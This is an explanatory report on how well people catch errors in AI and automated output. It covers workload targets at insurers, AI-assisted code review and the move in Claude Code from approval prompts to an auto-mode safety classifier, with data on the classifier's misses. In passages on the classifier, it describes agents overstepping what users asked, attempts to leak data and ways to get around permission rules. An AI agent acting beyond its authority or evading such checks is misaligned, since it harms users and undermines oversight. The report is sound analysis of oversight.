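Planted errors can improve a catch rate as well as measure it, because they make errors less rare. Airport security software does this by inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then telling the screener whether they caught it. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had got those right. When 50% of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images, but their mistakes shifted towards false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

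The shop would have to add 18 planted errors to its reviewer's 80 refunds a day to make 20% of the queue wrong. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 108 minutes and cost $54 a day. The 80 real refunds contain errors worth about $640 in losses, so the plan would pay for itself if the catch rate rose by more than eight percentage points. This estimate leaves out the cost of writing convincing errors and of any extra false alarms. A bonus for catching planted errors would also avoid the problem with paying for accuracy, because the company decides how many there are to catch.

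A second reader's value depends on how the company combines the two opinions. Majority voting helped in the fact-checking study, where most people were right. It made results worse for the blood cells when only 10% were cancerous, because the average student missed more than half of the cancerous ones. If three reviewers each catch 40% of errors, a majority vote will catch only 35%. If either of two such reviewers can stop an output, they will catch 64%, though they will also stop more correct outputs. Both figures assume that an error missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by another, but a forged receipt that fools one will often fool the other.

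The second reviewer also has less to find, because the first has already removed some errors. If the shop's two reviewers each catch 50% of the errors that reach them, the second saves $2 per refund (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $400) and costs $3. When two reviewers are equally good, the second saves the most at a 50% catch rate, so the shop would lose money by having a second reviewer check all its large refunds, whatever that rate is. It could still use one for the refunds on which the agent is least confident. With 12% of those wrong, a second reviewer could save up to $12 on each.

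Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first should stop the AI's answer from influencing it. The shop's reviewer would look at the photographs and enter an amount before seeing the agent's recommendation. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance. But the reviewer has to work out the answer instead of checking one. If that takes nine minutes instead of six, the review costs $4.50 and the catch rate needed to break even rises from 37.5% to 56%.

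Reviewers may not always do better by judging a case before they see the AI's output. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT made the best diagnoses when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave a second opinion. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. The study doesn't rule out judging first, because a doctor who records a view, reads the AI's and then makes the final decision is in a different position from either group. But it gives companies a reason to test both orders on their own cases.

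A company can also remove a tired reviewer's incentive to agree by making acceptance take as much effort as rejection. It could ask for a one-line reason in both cases or let people reject with one click too. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants had to explain their answer whether they accepted or rejected the agent's work, and they still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Equal effort isn't enough by itself, but participants might have accepted even more wrong answers if accepting had been easier. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for the shop's 80 daily refunds would take 40 minutes a day.

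Labelling a draft as unfinished is the easiest of these remedies. Atlassian gave a third group the polished proposal with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. The share of readers who considered it highly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and readers were as willing to criticise it as they were the unpolished version. Atlassian says this almost entirely removed the effect of the polish, but it doesn't report how often this group found the two flaws. The request for feedback may also explain part of the change. A label probably loses its effect if it appears on everything, and it makes little sense on a refund that the shop is about to pay.

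### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies build and deploy agents in ways that make people worse at overseeing them, which it summarizes as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. People also get less practice at the underlying work and gradually lose the ability to judge it.

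They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agent learns to produce more of them, and the next review becomes even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the company treats approval as evidence that the work was good.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep track of. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. A second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They answer that explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgement, and can't cure fatigue. A third objection is that well-aligned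 AI won't need oversight. They respond that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can reward outputs that people like but haven't examined.

The evidence on display design mostly supports them. A clearer summary made the Microsoft participants more confident without helping them catch more, and showing the fact-checkers the AI's verdict misled them when the verdict was wrong. But the fact-checkers did better with the right display, so using AI doesn't inevitably cause these problems.

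The claim that overseeing AI damages people's abilities over time has less support. The Polish colonoscopy results point that way, but those doctors were using AI to help them do a task, not reviewing an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on users' own reports and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, neither of which measures a catch rate. Jain's fact-checkers became more accurate with practice, though some of that gain may have come from weaker participants dropping out. The fact-checkers were also practising the same task they had to judge, and an employee who only approves an agent's refunds gets less of that practice. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

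This distinction affects which remedies a company should choose. If poor design causes most of the misses, a better screen could help the same reviewer the next day. If reviewers are losing skill, they need regular work without the AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend alongside breaks and rotation between tasks. To find out which problem it has, the shop could have some reviewers handle refunds unaided for one week a month and, over a year, compare their catch rates on planted errors with their colleagues' rates.

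The comparison would require the shop to track individual reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. Tracking could also distort the reviewers' work, because someone whose job depends on finding planted errors may learn to recognise those and still approve the forged receipt.

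## What happens to checks when speed and volume are measured

In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has 240 seconds per refund if there are 120 refunds, and 48 seconds if there are 600. An AI agent can cause that increase overnight because it drafts 600 decisions almost as easily as 120, but the reviewer reads no faster than before.

Work piles up even before the reviewer runs out of hours. Suppose the online shop's reviewer can clear an average of 20 refunds an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, refunds arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and the time each takes varies randomly around the average. The average time from a refund's arrival to its decision, in hours, is then 1 ÷ (20 − arrivals per hour):

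| Refunds arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours |

A review takes three minutes on average, but when 18 refunds arrive per hour, each takes an average of 30 minutes to get through, 27 of them spent waiting. One more refund per hour doubles the total to an hour. At 20 per hour, the queue keeps getting longer. A manager who wants the reviewer to be busy 95% of the time is therefore accepting a wait of nearly an hour. Customers notice that wait long before anyone notices a missed error, so the first complaints are likely to be about speed.

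### Four ways out of an overload

A day's reviews fit into the day only if

N × s × t ≤ R × H

where N is the number of refunds, s is the share that get a review, t is the time per review, R is the number of reviewers and H is the hours each one works. With 120 refunds at four minutes each, both sides equal eight hours. If N rises to 600, the left side becomes 40 hours. The shop can hire four more reviewers (R), review only a fifth of the refunds (s), spend 48 seconds on each (t), or let 480 refunds wait until tomorrow. Overtime raises H, but not fivefold.

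Suppose 12 of the 600 refunds are wrong, and a reviewer catches 75% of the errors they see in four minutes and 25% in 48 seconds. With these invented catch rates, the first day looks like this:

| | Wrong refunds stopped | Wrong refunds paid | Refunds completed per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire four more reviewers | 9 | 3 | 120 |
| Review a random fifth, pay the rest | 1.8 | 10.2 | 600 |
| Review everything in 48 seconds | 3 | 9 | 600 |
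| Let 480 refunds wait | 1.8 | 0.6, with 9.6 still in the queue | 120 |

If the shop's throughput metric is refunds completed per reviewer, reviewing fewer refunds or reviewing them faster scores five times as high as hiring or waiting. Yet hiring would save the shop money. Four more reviewers would cost $960 a day at the shop's usual $3 per six minutes, but they would stop six more wrong refunds a day than 48-second reviews do, saving $2,400 at $400 each. The $960 appears on the payroll, but the shop would see the $2,400 only if someone checked refunds it had already paid, because a wrong refund closes a case just as a right one does.

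Reviewing fewer refunds works better if the shop picks the ones the agent is least confident about. If the fifth it reviews contains eight of the 12 errors, four-minute reviews will stop six of them, twice as many as rushing through all 600 refunds. The shop would score the same on a speed target if it skipped refunds at random.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months.

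The system behind the denials, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is a list of tests and treatments paired with the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them, so it is much simpler than an AI agent. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to one of Cigna's doctors. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which made this step the human checkpoint. Former employees said doctors signed the denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

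Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Batch signing reduced the time per review almost to zero, which made small denials worthwhile. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial individually would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors.

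Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled. One of the doctors rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Wrong denials were much less visible, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. If van Terheyden had paid the bill instead of appealing, this denial would have looked the same as a correct one.

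Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and don't stop anyone from getting care. It declined to explain further.

If the figures are right, the doctors can't have read most of the files, but we can't tell from them how many denials were wrong. Where a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads for four minutes will reach the same answer as one who reads for a second. More time might not have helped with the other claims either, because two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. The doctors reviewing those claims needed more information on their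 screens as well as more time.

Cigna also timed its slower reviews. A 2024 ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022. The dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision made before a patient receives a treatment on whether to cover it. Most drug requests were supposed to take two to five minutes. Debby Day, who reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly two decades, said colleagues had told her they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes.

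Day also said her bosses had threatened to fire her if she didn't work faster, as Jill Shepherd recounts in a ProPublica newsletter. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," Day said. Cigna described her as a disgruntled former employee and said it expected thorough and independent reviews. It also said the journalists' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but didn't say how. According to the blog Ethical Psychology (2024), Cigna added that it was "reassessing its use" of the dashboard because the dashboard had created "inadvertent confusion".

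Patients have sued over PxDx in California and Connecticut, but no trial has yet tested whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as a review. In its answer to the California complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the court had already dismissed some of the claims. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider group of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027.

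### A target for agreeing with the machine

Cigna counted cases. At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, managers reportedly measured how closely patients' nursing-home stays matched a computer's prediction.

NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. A 2023 investigative series by the health news site STAT, which appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*, describes the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The tool predicted she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17.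 Medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

NaviHealth first told the case managers who monitored such patients to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days and later narrowed this target to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, calls this an overall target and reports that employees who didn't stick closely to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

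For Walter's predicted stay, 1% is four hours. An overall target allows more variation for any one patient, because long stays can offset short ones, but it is still very tight for a small team. Suppose a team has 100 patients with predicted stays of 20 days, the predictions are right on average, and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. If nobody changes stays to meet the target, the team's average will be within 1% of the prediction only about one time in five. With 10,000 patients, the average would be that close about 99% of the time. The same percentage could therefore fairly test the tool's accuracy across the whole company but give a team of five people an incentive to cut stays short.

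This kind of target damages a check more directly than a throughput metric does. A reviewer with a quota can still override the machine if they do it quickly. At naviHealth, a case manager who correctly kept a patient in the nursing home for an extra week moved further from the target, and more staff or time wouldn't have changed that. In effect, the target pushed down the override rate whether or not the overrides were right.

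UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe the process as follows:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, sets dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the nursing home. The coordinator can use nH Predict to help choose them.
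2. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor.
3. Only the doctor can refuse coverage, and does so by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict.

The company also agreed to produce documents showing that the doctors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

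Even on this account, the prediction can influence when a person looks at the case. A patient whose review falls on day 17 can lose coverage that day, while one whose review falls on day 24 probably keeps it until then. Coordinators with a target also have a reason to refer cases around the predicted date. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and there are 122 doctors in total. If each coordinator referred one case a day, each doctor would have about 39 minutes per case. At five referrals a day, that would fall to less than eight minutes. The careful individual review that UnitedHealth describes could be realistic at one referral a day but hard to carry out at five.

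The lawsuit behind this memorandum is about whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would decide claims. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance metrics were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny anything. The judge disagreed in March. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about care after hospital. It leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage. In September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

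The March order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth took over managing these claims at the same time, so the tool, the targets or the new managers could each explain the rise.

Another figure from the case, the tool's alleged "90% error rate", is weaker evidence than it sounds. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the complaint, which alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 denials could contain very few errors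 or a great many. An insurer could report an error rate of 0.18% by dividing reversals by all denials, while a critic could report 90% by dividing them by appeals. Estimating the real rate would require reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials.

### Code review as AI writes more

In software companies, a developer usually submits a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. Coding agents have increased the number of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, in which developers who adopted two coding agents went on to merge more pull requests, and the increase lasted. The number of reviewers doesn't automatically rise when developers write more code.

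Salerno and colleagues also cite Gao et al., who found that changes co-written by AI were merged faster than those written by people alone, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. The reviewers may have hurried, or the changes may have been easier to review. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes research on 33,707 pull requests by agents, about 28% of which were merged almost instantly. Agents tend to do well at small, clearly defined changes, and some of these, such as spelling corrections, may take only a minute to approve. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare changes of the same size and difficulty and count the faults found later.

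Larger effects appear in data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani reports these changes, among others:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Median duration of a review | 5.4 times as long |
| Average size of an agent's pull request | 51% larger |
| Pull requests merged without any review | Up 31% |
| Incidents per pull request | 3.4 times as many |

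The first and third rows fit an overloaded team that leaves some changes waiting and lets others through unread. Osmani believes nobody decided to stop reviewing, but reviewers couldn't keep up. Teams with mature engineering practices fared no better than the rest.

These figures call for caution, partly because Faros sells products to companies that want to manage this problem, as Osmani points out. A review that lasts 5.4 times as long may consist mostly of waiting. If the 31% is a rise in the number of unreviewed changes, not their share, it could merely reflect a rise in the total number of changes. The extra incidents could come from worse code, larger changes or weaker reviews, and the figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

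Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which developers reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by AI. They looked at the labelled code for longer and went through it differently, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Their behaviour also differed from what they had said they would do. A company that asks its developers whether they check AI code carefully may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

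In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would tighten its checks after a series of outages, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code.

A rule like this adds a checkpoint without adding anyone to staff it. Suppose ten junior engineers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes a senior engineer 20 minutes. The reviews would take ten hours a day, so two senior engineers would each spend more than half their working day on them. With only one senior engineer, the reviews will get shorter, the changes will wait, or engineers will stop mentioning that they used AI.

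Other companies add AI reviewers. According to Osmani, Anthropic reports that its AI code reviewer raised the share of its pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%. This is probably an improvement, since many of those changes would otherwise have received a glance and an approval, but it doesn't mean people are reading more of the code.

### Evidence on time pressure

None of these cases isolates the effect of speed. Cigna's doctors lacked information as well as time, naviHealth's target rewarded agreement, and the software teams changed their tools and output at the same time. Developers told Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, that time pressure affects how closely they check an agent's work, but this evidence is self-reported.

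*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) isolated the effect of time by varying how long people had to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion. More time made them less likely to stay anchored to the suggestion. In a second experiment, people got more time and an explanation when the AI was less confident, which improved their decisions when the AI had low confidence and was wrong. The participants had no quotas or colleagues, and their jobs weren't at stake. The experiments therefore support the idea that time affects how people use AI suggestions, but they don't measure how many errors a claims department misses when its target rises.

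The shop could test this by randomly assigning its reviewers 60, 120 or 240 refunds on different days, with the same share of planted errors each time, and comparing the catch rates. It would also need to count how many correct refunds they stopped, because a rushed reviewer might reject anything unfamiliar. If the catch rate were the same at 120 refunds as at 60, the shop could safely assign 120. Without such a test, a company doesn't know whether its target is too high or too low.

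### Measures that act on the workload

The most direct remedy is to cap the number of items per reviewer, such as with the maximum workload per shift that the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends. The shop might set the cap at 120 refunds a day, but it also needs a rule for any refunds above that number. If the shop pays them automatically, the cap protects the reviewer's attention, but more errors go through unread. If the extra refunds wait for review, the manager can use the backlog to work out how many more reviewers the shop needs.

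A company can also stop taking in work when the queue is full. When 19 refund requests arrive an hour, the shop's customers wait an average of an hour for a decision. If the shop allows no more than ten requests in the queue, including the one under review, the average wait falls to about 15 minutes, but about 7% of requests arrive when the queue is full. Those could go to a second reviewer, or be held outside the queue until the evening, with a message telling the customer when to expect an answer. If an agent starts the work by itself, such as rewriting old code, it can pause when the queue is full.

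Software teams can refuse unfinished work. Osmani recommends that reviewers accept a change only if it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test results and proof that someone has run it. This shifts some of the work back to whoever submitted the change and limits how much an agent can add to the queue. In the research on agents' pull requests, simple signals such as file types and the size of the change predict which changes will need a lot of review, so a team can set those aside before anyone starts reviewing them.

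Changing what managers measure is cheaper, at least at first. The pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, according to the article that PNHP republished. Its pharmacists weren't checking AI output, but they too had to be fast and accurate. Dropping the metric helps only if the workload also becomes manageable, because a reviewer with 600 refunds to check in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, even without a target.

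Paying or ranking reviewers by the number of errors they find, instead of by speed, would reward whoever happened to get the worst refunds, as well as anyone who rejected correct ones. Planted errors avoid the first problem, because every reviewer can get the same number, but the ranking would still be noisy. If one reviewer catches 70% of errors and another catches 60%, and each gets 50 planted errors, the weaker reviewer will score higher about one time in eight. The shop could use the scores to decide who needs training or a lighter load long before the scores were reliable enough to set pay.

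Auditing approved items shows how many more errors get through under a speed target. In the example with 600 refunds, about 0.5% of the refunds paid after four-minute reviews are wrong, compared with 1.5% after 48-second reviews. An auditor who re-examined 1,000 paid refunds would expect to find about five errors in the first case and 15 in the second, a large enough gap to notice. At ten minutes per refund, the audit would cost about $5,000, roughly what the shop loses in two days from the faster reviews. The auditor should be someone whose own targets don't depend on the result, because an operations manager who has just reported a fivefold rise in output has little reason to look for the extra errors.

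## Approval prompts in coding agents, and their replacement by automatic review

A vendor can also relieve overloaded reviewers by taking decisions away from them. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic did this in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Claude Code used to ask the developer for approval before most actions. Since August, a second AI model has reviewed those actions by default, at first only on some plans. Anthropic has published its reasons, its data and most of the dates, so outsiders can follow this change more closely than most decisions about where people check AI output.

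### How a coding agent asks

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads files, edits two of them, installs a missing package and runs the test. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a developer using what is now called Manual mode gets an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. This job could produce four prompts, and a long one hundreds.

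Developers can reduce the number of approval prompts with an allow-rule, which approves a type of action in advance. They can write one in a settings file or choose "Yes, and don't ask again" at a prompt, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes. They can also switch to a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, or to "bypassPermissions", which turns off nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends "bypassPermissions" only inside a sealed-off environment where the agent can't damage anything important.

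An allow-rule can be much broader than it looks. A developer who is tired of approving test scripts might allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so the rule approves almost anything the agent can write in Python. Rules that forbid a command can be too narrow, because they match the command as written, as Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. A rule against the download tool "curl" therefore doesn't stop an agent that calls the same tool by its full path, "/usr/bin/curl".

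### How users had already moved the check

By the summer of 2026, many users had moved or removed the checkpoint themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected when the agent presented one | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
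| Users who had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, which are almost as broad. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone with an allow-rule had one that covered almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

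Users also tend to approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how much autonomy people give its agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so some had switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent. However, the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

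Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone can't show whether they do, just as an override rate can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. If one prompt in 1,000 were for something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and users who approve 97% would be refusing mostly harmless ones.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of approval prompts. The higher rate shows that people engage with plans, but a developer can reject a plan simply because they'd prefer a different design. They have much less reason to reject a request to run the tests.

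### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps:

1. Low-risk actions skip the classifier. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, since the developer can reverse those edits later. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but Claude Code sets aside very broad ones.
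2. The classifier gives every other action a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before it decides.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running with no way to ask a person, it stops.

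The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. As a result, it sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If a developer says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

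In tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

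The set has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This means people had stopped some of these actions themselves, and the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

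### From option to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode on 24 March 2026, as a preview for its Team plan, and opened it to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen another default might get one message asking whether they wanted to switch.

Companies on the Enterprise plan, and those that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, at first had to opt in, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. The opt-in requirement lasted about six weeks. Since version 2.1.283, released in late September, auto mode has been the default mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Administrators can still choose a different default or disable auto mode.

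On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

*Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) distinguishes choosing auto mode, as Vonk had done before August, from making it the default, which also affects people who never thought about it. But the old default was also Anthropic's choice, and people who had never opened the settings got hundreds of prompts because of it.

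On 1 July, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which the agent could continue without an answer if a person hadn't responded to its question within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, calls this a "misfeature" and says the documentation covered it only afterwards. According to the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, version 2.1.200 made the timer optional.

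Anthropic later chose the opposite rule for dangerous deletions. According to its changelog, Claude Code has since 23 September refused such a command if nobody answers the approval prompt within two minutes, and the agent continues with other work. This applies in auto mode and when prompts are bypassed.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

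The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Keeping reviewers like these testers as a second check on the classifier would have added almost nothing. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

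Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' drop fits the usual decline in attention, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Testers who approve everything quickly could reach the 50th prompt sooner than those who read each command, so the later group may contain more careless people.

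Approving a deletion in the test environment also destroyed nothing of value, so the testers might have read less carefully than developers whose own work is at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode in Claude Code complete about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article written for Anthropic, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it stops less often. It also designed the comparison, which no outside group appears to have repeated.

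The gap is probably too large for these problems to reverse. Even if developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 54%, while the classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases, which were harder for it than the commands in the experiment. But the experiment only compares the classifier with Claude Code's existing prompts. A prompt that explained in plain words what a command would delete, and whether the developer could recover it, might have produced a much higher catch rate.

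### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for its actions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

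Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more work that could cause serious harm, even if people checked it well.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it flagged in each mode. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 63 and 72 per 100,000 sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic could avoid both problems by randomly assigning willing customers to one mode or the other and counting harm across all their sessions.

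The figure from Gusto, a software company, is weaker still. About 10% of sessions there since mid-May had included a block by the classifier, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that it is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's tests, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

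### What independent studies add

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of giving an AI agent permission. The 113 participants, who didn't work in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

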